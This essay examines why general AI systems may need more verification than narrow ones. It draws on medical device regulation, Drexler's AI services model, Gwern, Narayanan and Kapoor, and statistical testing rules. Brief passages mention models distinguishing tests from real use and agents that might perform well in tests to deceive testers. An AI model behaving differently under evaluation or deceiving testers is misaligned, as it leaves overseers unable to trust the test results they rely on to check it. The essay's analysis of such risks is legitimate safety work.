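# Verification and trust costs in deploying general and narrow AI systems

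## Why a general system might be deployed later than a narrow one

Before a hospital, a bank or an army relies on an AI system, someone has to verify it, which means gathering evidence, by testing, proof, review or monitoring, that the system or one of its outputs does what it should. The amount of verification needed seems to grow with the range of requests a system accepts. If so, systems with a single task should be deployed earlier than systems that accept almost any request. Deployment here means real use, where errors have consequences, and not just making a system available.

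Two medical products show why a general system is harder to test than a narrow one. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared qXR-PTX-PE, a program that reads adults' chest X-rays, to look for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse). A tester can collect X-rays with and without these two conditions and count the program's mistakes. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, takes any medical question a person can type, and more than 300 million people a week ask it about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A tester can't list every question it will receive, let alone test them all.

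### Models, products and uses

A narrow AI system is one that its maker builds and offers for one task or a short list of tasks. A general system accepts an open-ended range of tasks, most of which nobody listed in advance. In medicine, *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow from broad AI by intended purpose, the use a maker declares for a product. It defines narrow AI as having one clear intended purpose, and broad AI as having functions across several domains and no single purpose.

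These are the ends of a scale, and chest radiology products alone cover a good part of it. qXR-PTX-PE looks for two findings. DeepHealth's Chest XRay covers four categories of findings, including nodules and abnormalities of the space around the lungs, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Aidoc's First Read is more general because it drafts the text of a preliminary report on the X-ray, and ChatGPT is near the general end of the scale. First Read has not been cleared yet, but it has a Breakthrough Device designation, which the FDA gives to promising devices still on their way to approval, as Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes.

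It also matters whether one is comparing models or products, because a narrow product can run on a broader model. DeepHealth's product runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can support many products. The data here are large volumes of chest X-rays, and the company plans to add further findings on the same base. The FDA cleared the product, which is narrower than the model. OpenAI does something similar with a much broader base. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) describes a pattern of building specialised products, such as a study mode for students, on the company's core models.

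People also use products in ways that don't match their intended scope. OpenAI first gave a limited group of users a dedicated health space within ChatGPT, and more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it. A general model can therefore enter serious use early, inside a narrow product, and a product with modest declared aims can end up with very broad use. The expectation that general systems come later applies to products and uses, not to when the underlying models appear.

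### Checking the system or checking its outputs

System verification means checking a system once, before use, so that people can rely on its later outputs. One example is the test of BriefCase, a program that flags suspected pneumothorax. According to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a book on US radiology rules, the test set held 619 chest X-rays, 139 with the condition and 480 without. The program flagged 94.2% of the positive cases and correctly cleared 90.8% of the negative ones, leaving 8 missed cases and 44 false alarms. A hospital can use these figures to decide how to handle the program's flags, as long as its patients and machines resemble those in the test. That condition is hard to meet even for one task. The FDA's rules for such software, in the copy kept by the consultancy Innolitics, require enough test cases from each important group, including groups defined by related diseases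 and by how the image was taken.

Output verification means checking each result as it appears, regardless of what is known about the system that produced it. For example, a radiologist might read every X-ray that a program has flagged. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models verification as a cost that rises with the depth of the check. A glance catches obvious errors, while deeper checks require recomputing the result, comparing it with outside sources or asking an expert. In the model, each task given to the AI adds the cost of checking the result, plus the cost of redoing the work if the check finds an error.

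Suppose the AI makes errors in 10% of tasks, a $4 check catches 80% of those errors, and redoing a task by hand costs $50. Checking and correcting would then cost an average of $4 + (0.10 × 0.80 × $50) = $8 per task, far less than the $50 per task for doing everything by hand. The check would still miss errors in 2% of tasks.

System verification and output verification can partly substitute for each other. A general system that nobody could test in full may still be usable if each answer is easy to check. But the maker verifies the system once per version, which spreads the effort over every later use, whereas output verification takes effort every time.

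### Trust costs and who pays them

Trust costs are what a deployer spends or forgoes because it cannot yet rely on a system. They include pay for staff who review outputs, insurance, the work of getting approvals, and revenue lost to delay or to restrictions on what the system may do. With medical software, for example, the maker pays for the trial and the application for approval, while the hospital that installs it pays for the clinicians' time.

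Liability further divides the costs when something goes wrong. Freyer and colleagues distinguish product liability, which falls on the manufacturer, from liability for fault, which can fall on the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer, depending on whose carelessness caused the injury. They expect assigning liability to be highly complex for systems that coordinate many devices at once. A hospital's lawyers may well consider that uncertainty a drawback in itself.

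A deployer can also shift the work of verification and the risk of error to people who never negotiated terms for accepting them. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company encourages users to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider, which leaves patients responsible for checking the output. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* argues that the risks of error from general assistants fall almost entirely on consumers, and that companies keep these products outside device rules by disclaiming medical advice in their terms of service.

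European law is similarly permissive. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that whether a tool counts as a medical device generally depends on the purpose its manufacturer intended, so a general tool does not become one merely because people use it for medicine. Courts may still shift some of the burden back to developers. The lawsuit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard people who seek health advice.

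### Three claims that can fail separately

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, built a version of the argument around task-focused AI services, but in its plainest form it consists of three claims:

1. Wider scope needs more evidence.
2. Missing evidence delays deployment.
3. Competition does not cancel the delay.

A general system's wider scope might delay its deployment because evidence gathered on one task is a poor guide to the next. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* tested general commercial models on images of the retina, and cautions that the findings may not apply to other clinical fields or other kinds of image. A general system also has many possible uses, and it is hard to think of them all. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall an early Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations,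 apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns.

For OpenAI's work on health, more than 260 physicians commented on model outputs over 600,000 times, across 30 areas of focus. Spread evenly, that is about 20,000 comments per area, compared with 619 X-rays in the BriefCase test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used the comments to shape the model as well as to judge it. Its evaluations also score answers against criteria that physicians wrote, whereas the BriefCase test produced an error rate for one declared use.

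The claim about scope would fail if skill on some tasks were good evidence of skill on the rest, because testing a sample of tasks would then be enough. How much a sample can show about the other tasks is a statistical question. The claim is also weaker where outputs are easy to check. A narrow scope does not guarantee good evidence, either. The same essay describes a sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

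Missing evidence delays deployment only if someone has both the power and a reason to stop it. In intensive care, the regulator has that power. Freyer and colleagues list 26 AI devices approved for intensive care and no approved broad system, and they call the path to market clear for narrow tools and difficult for broad ones. Chest X-ray programs continue to receive clearance, including Rayvolve AZchest, which the FDA (2026) cleared on August 28, and one from DeepHealth, which announced its clearance on September 16. Yet some broad products have reached users despite missing evidence. Freyer and colleagues say Glass Health, a broad assistant for clinicians, is already on sale but lacks the approval it would need in the EU. ChatGPT reached its hundreds of millions of health users without a device approval, under a declared purpose that does not include diagnosis.

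The claim about competition is the most disputed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which automating a task becomes less expensive as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while verifying the result becomes more expensive because feedback arrives late and experts are scarce. Firms in the model deploy without verification rather than wait, and hidden risks accumulate.

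That result comes from a model, and Narayanan and Kapoor's observations point the other way. They compiled about 50 applications in which institutions use predictions about individuals to make decisions, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most still used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They give safety as a major reason. Their evidence covers consequential decisions made by institutions, many of them regulated, and may not apply to a consumer app whose maker faces several rivals.

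### When a deployer tests and when it ships

Both the delay and the pressure against it can go into one rule. A deployer should test further if the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of testing plus the profit lost by waiting. In symbols, it tests when

*s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C* + *m* × *T*

where *H* is the harm a failure would do, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of that failure without and with the test, and *s* is the share of the harm that the deployer itself would bear. On the other side, *C* is the price of the test, *m* the profit lost per month of waiting, and *T* the number of months.

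A hypothetical firm has a product ready to ship. A three-month test costs $2 million plus $1 million a month in forgone profit, or $5 million in total. The test finds faults that the firm can then repair, which cuts the chance of a $100 million failure from 8% to 2%. This reduces the expected loss by $6 million, more than the test costs, so the firm tests. Either of two changes would reverse that decision.

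| Situation (invented figures) | Expected loss avoided | Cost of testing and waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, firm bears all the harm | $6 million | $5 million | Test |
| A rival doubles the monthly loss | $6 million | $8 million | Ship |
| No rival, firm bears half the harm | $3 million | $5 million | Ship |

In the last row, a monopolist that can leave half the damage with its customers has the same reason to skip the test as a firm under competitive pressure, which is the loss a deployer expects from waiting while rivals go ahead. Competitive pressure gets most of the blame for hasty releases. Either change can be smaller than in the table and still lead the firm to skip the test. It does so once the monthly loss passes about $1.33 million, or once its share of the harm drops below five sixths.

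Suppose the product's scope widens, so that the same $5 million buys a test that covers only some of what users will ask and cuts the chance of failure from 8% to 6%. The test now reduces the expected loss by $2 million, which is less than it costs, so it is no longer worth running. On this rule, costlier evidence makes a firm less inclined to test but does not by itself make it wait. The untested product carries an expected loss of $8 million. A firm that expects to earn $20 million from it ships at once, while a firm that expects $7 million holds it back until testing gets cheaper or better. A firm therefore delays only if its expected loss from the product exceeds its expected profit, or if an outsider, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, refuses to proceed without the evidence.

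The rule also assumes that the firm knows the 8% and the 2%. That is roughly true for a program with two findings and a test set of several hundred X-rays, but much less so for a general system. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice, and report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A firm with a general system is therefore guessing at both probabilities, and can easily guess too low if it is eager to release the system.

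A firm can also deploy a system in stages instead of choosing between a full test and a full release. Freyer and colleagues recommend that hospitals test a system on stored data, then in simulation, then use it under supervision, and finally introduce it gradually, increasing its autonomy step by step. Staging lets a deployer earn something while it gathers evidence, which reduces the profit lost by waiting, and it limits the harm an early failure can do. However, it also restricts how the system can be used and requires staff to spend time on checking.

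## Two forecasts that testing would hold back general AI

The expectation that testing favours narrow systems is older than ChatGPT. When Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, many people who studied AI risk expected the most capable AI to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. An AGI agent would be a single system that could do nearly any intellectual task, improve itself and pursue goals in the wider world.

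Drexler expected a growing collection of AI services instead. Each would perform a bounded task, such as translating text or designing an aircraft part, and one would build new services. Together they would eventually match anything an AGI agent could do, so he calls the model comprehensive AI services. AGI agents would come later, if people built them at all. He offers this partly as a description of where AI development was heading and partly as advice, which makes it harder to score as a forecast.

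### Why services would be easier to test

Drexler separates the process that develops an AI system from the system that people use. A translation service, for example, doesn't need to include the tools for building translation services. Its developer can use far more computing power and data in development than the service will ever use, then release a fixed version. He writes that stable products built for specific purposes "lend themselves to extensive pre-deployment testing and validation".

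Testers can work out what to test from the system's specific purpose, and their results still apply after release because the system is stable. An agent that keeps rewriting itself has neither advantage, since the version in use next month may not be the one that passed the test.

Testers can also test components separately. Drexler expects developers to assemble complex systems from components for vision, motion planning or language understanding, and to reuse components that have proved reliable. Suppose a company sells ten products, each with five components. Testing every component afresh for every product takes 50 component tests. If the products draw their components from a shared set of eight, the company needs only eight component tests. It still needs ten tests of the assembled products because, as Drexler accepts, stable components can behave in unexpected ways when combined.

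In his account, a component tested separately also has no reason to deceive the tester, whereas one inside an agent with its own goals might do well in a test because the agent has such a reason. Developers can also have independent systems criticise each other's proposals, much as companies hire outside teams to try to break into their own systems.

In a section titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler argues that AGI agents would not be useful enough to make these problems unimportant. Customers want specific services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service of that kind needs every ability an AI could have. When someone wants a new service, the development services can build it. He argues that military and economic competition create demand for results, and that an AGI agent is only one way to get them, and a riskier one.

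In Drexler's account, general agents come late mainly because few people have a practical need for them, rather than because a regulator or cautious buyer holds back an untested product. Easier testing is one of several reasons to prefer the alternative.

Drexler thinks competition will often force people to hand AI control of what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, because humans respond too slowly. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could instead offer a person several excellent options, and even a hurried leader could choose one. A long-term strategy can also provide for fast reactions. For example, planners revised US nuclear strategy over decades, and it allows for immediate retaliation. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority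 unless someone more powerful removes them.

Drexler concedes that AGI will probably appear "unless actively prevented", because many people want to build it and advanced services would make it easier. He hopes that by then other advanced AI services will help people to control it. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later statement by him that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

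### The pull towards agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will beat systems that only advise. Gwern is responding to Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", which calculates and displays an answer but leaves the action to a person, as a map application does when it suggests a route. The argument doesn't apply to Drexler's whole model, because his services can include agents with bounded tasks, but it bears on his claim that people can keep choosing among options without losing to competitors.

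Part of the argument is that human review limits how much AI can speed up a process. If review takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. However good the AI becomes, the limit is twice as fast when review takes half the time and ten times as fast when it takes a tenth. Better AI therefore increases the reward for removing the reviewer, and a firm may even accept an AI that is worse in other respects to do so.

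Reviewers may also become less useful over time. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. Players at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and eventually lost games through their own slips, such as clicking on the wrong square. A person who approves nearly every suggestion loses practice and checks less carefully. Output verification then still takes time but catches few errors.

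Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to study or which experiment to run. An agent can always decline to act and just give advice, so in principle, with enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should do at least as well as a tool. But this compares only performance. A system that can act in more ways gives a tester more to check, and a buyer who needs evidence may prefer the tool even if the agent is better on average. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this pressure, saying that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

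In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) responds to Drexler, arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. For testing, this means that dividing a system into parts may only move the difficulty. If the parts are simple, most of the risk lies in how they interact, and if they are capable, each is nearly as hard to test as a general system.

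Many tasks may not divide cleanly. Ngo gives the example of writing his own comments, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. It is unclear how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. He says AI systems may well develop internal parts, but requiring people to specify or even understand those parts would make a system uncompetitive. Developers already got better results by training a whole system at once than by designing its pieces by hand. If many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build them once, in a system that picks up new tasks quickly.

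Ngo's objection about strategic decisions doesn't depend on speed. He argues that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company might then merge its narrow systems into one that makes decisions to pursue an open-ended goal such as shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous, but they disagree about how likely it is. Drexler replies that senior people will want to keep their authority, which is a claim about owners and boards as much as about technology.

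Ngo nonetheless accepts much of the order Drexler predicts. He finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. He doubts whether this pattern will last once AI becomes much more powerful.

### Narrow products on one general model

Drexler published his report just before foundation models became the usual starting point for AI products, and it covers little of their economics. He describes developers building many differentiated systems and combining them. Developers have since found it cheaper to train one broad model and adapt it.

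To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that training a model from scratch costs $100 million per task, so 20 tasks cost $2 billion. If a foundation model costs $1 billion and adapting it costs $5 million per task, the same 20 tasks cost $1.1 billion, and the next 20 add only $100 million. The saving grows with every task, which favours a few companies that can afford the initial investment.

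Testing doesn't get cheaper in the same way. If each product needs $10 million of testing, that is about 9% of the cost of a product built from scratch, but two thirds of the cost of adding one to an existing foundation model. Testing then becomes the main expense in entering a new field. This supports the idea that missing evidence delays serious uses, because the model is ready long before anyone has tested it for a particular purpose.

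Drexler's case for testing the finished product still holds, because a tester can count a chest X-ray program's mistakes even if the program runs on a foundation model, as DeepHealth's does. Drexler argued that a narrow task can draw on very broad knowledge. A translation service might benefit from knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology even if it only translates.

Drexler's case for reusable components is weaker under these conditions. A foundation model is a reused component, but nobody can test it for every product that will rely on it, and a fault in it can turn up in all of them. Shared faults also weaken checks by other AI systems. Drexler's checks need independent reviewers, but two products adapted from the same model may make the same mistakes. A hospital that uses one to check the other could mistake their agreement for evidence that both are right.

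The order also differs from the one Drexler expected, since the broad model now comes first and the narrow products follow. The model's owner can sell access to it directly, as a chat assistant, without waiting for any of those products to pass a test. A chat assistant fits neither side of Drexler's comparison well, because it has no specific purpose but is also far from a self-modifying agent with its own goals. His argument that AGI agents offer little extra value therefore gives the owner no reason to hold back the assistant.

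### Slow adoption of a general technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* when foundation models already existed. In this April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. By "normal," they mean that people can control AI and that its effects depend on institutions. They compare its likely importance to that of electricity or the internet.

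They separate four processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use one, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through society. Invention can move quickly while the other three lag. One survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to raise measured productivity, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and the work inside.

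Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow the diffusion of AI further in tasks where errors have serious consequences. Testers struggle to anticipate all the conditions in which a complex model will operate, as Epic's sepsis tool showed, and regulators enforce limits on how such models are used. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in these tasks.

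The essay also explains why a more general method doesn't remove the delay. Its "ladder of generality" ranks computing methods by how little work a programmer must do to get a computer to perform a new task. In conventional programming, the programmer writes out the logic, while in machine learning, they collect examples instead. Large language models reduce the work further and make it fairly easy to build a translation application, for example. But it doesn't follow that nobody will need to develop separate applications at the top of the ladder.

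Narayanan and Kapoor answer with the "capability-reliability gap", the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably enough for real use. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic trials, which produced better data. But this took over two decades, because developers could only safely expand each round of trials a little beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap in agents that book travel or serve customers, where mistakes are less serious than a crash but still too serious for an agent to learn freely from them.

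This argument complements Drexler's, which shows why a narrow product is easier to test, while they show why cheap development of new applications doesn't produce cheap evidence that the applications work. It also depends less on how developers build AI, since it applies both to a specialised program and to a product based on a general model. However, the evidence for it is of mixed kinds. Electricity spread slowly in large part because of buildings and machinery, whereas a chat assistant reaches users through phones they already own. They reply that people who have access to a product haven't necessarily adopted it, because they still need time to change their habits and learn what can go wrong.

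Their view of human review is surprisingly close to Gwern's. If a person must approve every action, they write, the reviewer will either approve actions without really checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. They put more faith in audits, monitoring, automatic shutdown when a system exceeds safety limits, and restricted access to data and tools. They expect market forces to encourage such controls, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. That expectation is most plausible where the buyer notices the errors and bears the consequences.

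### Races that regulation can end

Competition could break this pattern if companies deployed AI without adequate control for fear of losing to rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such races to the bottom as an old problem, with US examples from steamboats, mining, meatpacking, clothing factories and early aviation. In their account, companies neglected safety because much of the harm fell on customers and workers, who couldn't easily judge the risks, and the races ended once regulation made companies pay for the harm.

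Regulation can do this in more than one way, and which way works depends on why a firm skips testing. The hypothetical firm with a product ready to ship could skip its test either because others bore half the harm or because a rival had raised the cost of waiting. Full liability removes only the first reason. With a rival, testing and waiting still cost more than the whole loss they avoid. A rule that makes the rival test as well can solve this, because the firm then loses fewer customers while it waits. The essay's remedies include liability, required standards with inspections, and labels that help buyers judge safety.

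Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that races are specific to sectors and need sector-specific rules. Their favourable example is driverless cars, where the more careful companies also did better commercially. Their unfavourable example is social media, where TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms in their feeds, and regulators were slow to act. After a crash, people can usually trace the harm to a product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm harmed a particular person. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so their general optimism depends on which kind is more common.

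They see less reason for countries to race to deploy AI, because accidents from careless adoption mostly hurt the country that allows them. They compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, and local fear of accidents held the industry back. They exclude military AI, citing classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, so their analysis leaves out the field where a government might be most willing to accept accidents at home for an advantage abroad.

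They would also be troubled by adoption so fast that regulation might come too late, but as of April 2025 they had seen no examples of "rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even in the absence of regulation". The widespread use of ChatGPT for health questions is an obvious candidate, but whether it counts depends on how often people act on the answers without asking a clinician. A parent who reads an explanation of a blood test is relying on ChatGPT less than one who decides against going to hospital because of its answer. The number of users doesn't capture this difference, and the essay itself warns against measuring adoption without measuring how intensively people use a product.

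### Critics and revisions

An article in Prospect gives medical evidence that fits the forecast. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. The hospital adopted AI quickly but did not replace its doctors. The article's writer is sympathetic to the essay but worries about the word "normal".

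*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor start from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually, infer that AI is continuous with past technologies, and then conclude that it is normal. A technology could spread slowly and still be unlike any before it. The objection weakens their broader conclusions about control but leaves their account of delay in safety-critical work largely intact, because that account depends only on AI spreading gradually.

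*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) offers a more direct challenge. Theahura thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it can, some limits on diffusion would loosen. For example, a shortage of expert reviewers would matter less if AI could review reliably. Other limits would remain, because a regulator could still require a trial that follows patients for five years, even if AI ran it.

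In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their position in a weaker form. Its core is now the causal claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so institutions have many chances to shape them between development and use. They call this a very weak claim and say that some readers find it almost tautological. They also concede that they should have been clearer about what "normal" doesn't mean, since they expect AI's social effects to be hard to predict. The restatement is easier to defend than the original forecast but harder to test, because someone could accept it and still expect hospitals or banks to adopt general systems within a few years.

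The position on self-improving AI has also changed. The 2025 guide presents the causal claim as true even if AI systems begin to improve themselves, because many limits on their power lie outside the systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs. He named recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, as a possible cause. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but he told his audience that their field was the first to face the question of how to adapt, with AI capabilities advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research.

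## How the testing needed grows with the range of tasks

Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons why broad uses of AI are hard to test, but they don't calculate how much more testing a broader system needs. For a single task, a simple statistical rule gives the number of tests needed. Going from one task to 100 can require no extra testing or about 250 times as much, depending on what the developer promises.

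### Testing one task

Suppose a program fails in a share *p* of cases. It gets through one randomly chosen case with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough cases that a program failing at that rate would rarely get through them all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*). For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 2,994.2, so the program has to complete 2,995 cases without a failure. The 95% is the chance that the test catches a program that fails once in 1,000 cases, so about five out of 100 such programs would pass by luck.

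Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, the number of cases needed is roughly 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to eight widely used sets of safety questions for AI models. The largest has 2,100 questions, too few to show a rate of 1 in 1,000. Seven are large enough to show a rate of 1 in 100, which takes 299 questions.

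A program can fail this test even if it is better than the standard requires. One that fails once in 10,000 cases, ten times better than the standard, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 cases. A single failure raises the number of cases needed to about 4,740. Looser standards require far fewer cases. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI control programs in simulation, about 45 failure-free runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

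The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. Kaur makes a rough correction by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 2,995 prompts provide about as much evidence as 1,580 independent ones.

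The cases also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. The prompts in the sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions, so passing a test on them is weak evidence that a system is safe in ordinary use. If a system can tell tests from real use, the tester can't assume that its behaviour in tests is representative, however carefully they choose the cases.

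Finally, someone has to recognise a failure. Developers often leave this to another AI model, but *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) reports that a single AI judge approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers. If a judge misses 38% of failures, the 2,995 cases needed rise to about 4,800, and if it misses 94%, they rise to about 50,000. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes that the tester estimate the judge's error rates on a small set of examples and allow for them before certifying the model.

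### Extending the rule to 100 tasks

A developer with a system that performs 100 tasks could make three different promises about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Promise, with 95% confidence | Failure-free trials per task | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The average over a known mix of uses is below 1 in 1,000 | About 30, if all tasks are equally common | 2,995 |
| Each task, judged separately, is below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 299,500 |
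| All 100 tasks are below 1 in 1,000 at once | About 7,600 | About 760,000 |

To estimate the average failure rate, the tester draws cases at random from the mix of uses. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula, so 10,000 tasks would need no more trials than one. But a low average can include a task that often fails. If one of 100 tasks makes up 1% of use and fails one time in ten, and the others never fail, the average failure rate is only 1 in 1,000. A clinic that used the system for that task half the time would see a failure rate of 5%, fifty times the advertised figure.

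Testing each task separately prevents this but takes 100 times as much testing. Some bad tasks still pass, because each test has its own 5% chance of error. If every task had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about five of the 100 would pass.

A developer who wants 95% confidence in all 100 claims together can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the tests. Each test may then be wrong only 0.05% of the time, and ln(0.0005) / ln(0.999) gives 7,598 trials per task. The number per task rises slowly as tasks are added, to about 9,900 with 1,000 tasks, for a total of 9.9 million trials.

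A wider scope needs more evidence only if the developer promises something about each task. A hospital that wants a general system for one purpose can test that purpose and ignore the other 99. A company that invites the public to ask anything must either rely on an average or make promises it hasn't tested. For a task that nobody listed, the number of tests *n* is zero, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 1 whatever the failure rate *p*, and the rule supports no claim about that task.

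### Combinations of conditions

Even one task can contain many cases. If *m* yes-or-no conditions affect the result, they form 2*ᵐ* combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 conditions and more than a million for 20. Software engineers have a way to avoid testing every combination.

Suppose three conditions might confuse a chest X-ray program: a portable machine, a patient lying down and a pacemaker. There are eight combinations, but four X-rays cover every pair of conditions:

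| X-ray | Portable machine | Lying down | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | Yes |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. If the program fails whenever a patient with a pacemaker is lying down, X-ray D will reveal the fault. However, none of the four X-rays has all three conditions, so the tester will miss a fault that occurs only when all three are present. That combination may be common among very sick patients.

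Testing only combinations of a few settings saves more tests as the number of settings grows. In an example from *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from NIST, the US standards agency, 13 tests cover every combination of three settings among ten on/off settings, while testing all ten together would take 1,024. The guide also describes a phone app that has to work with 172,800 combinations of settings. At 15 minutes each, testing them all would take about 24 staff-years, but 29 tests cover every combination of two settings and 137 cover every combination of three. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, so adding settings requires few extra tests. Kuhn, a NIST researcher, gives the example of 34 switches that can be set in 17 billion ways, for which 85 tests cover every combination of four switches.

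This works because most software faults depend on only a few conditions. In one NASA application that NIST studied, a single value triggered 67% of failures, and one or two values triggered 93%. But in other software, testing only pairs can miss 10% to 40% of faults or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all the failures studied involved six conditions or fewer, and recommends covering combinations of four to six when the stakes are high.

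The method works less well for AI systems. One test per combination is enough for a program that always fails on a faulty combination, but an AI model may fail only some of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of 1,024 combinations would take about 3.07 million trials. NIST's finding also comes from conventional software, in which programmers write explicit instructions for particular values, and it may not hold for neural networks. Above all, the tester needs a list of conditions and the correct output for each test. A radiologist can supply both for a chest X-ray program, but nobody can supply them for every conversation with a chat assistant.

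### Flight software and the limits of testing

A narrow system can also be impossible to test well enough if the permitted failure rate is very low. The most critical systems in civil aviation must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this standard as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

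In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli work out how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too little evidence for a good estimate.

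Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for a program whose failure rate fell with each repair. If the trend held, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

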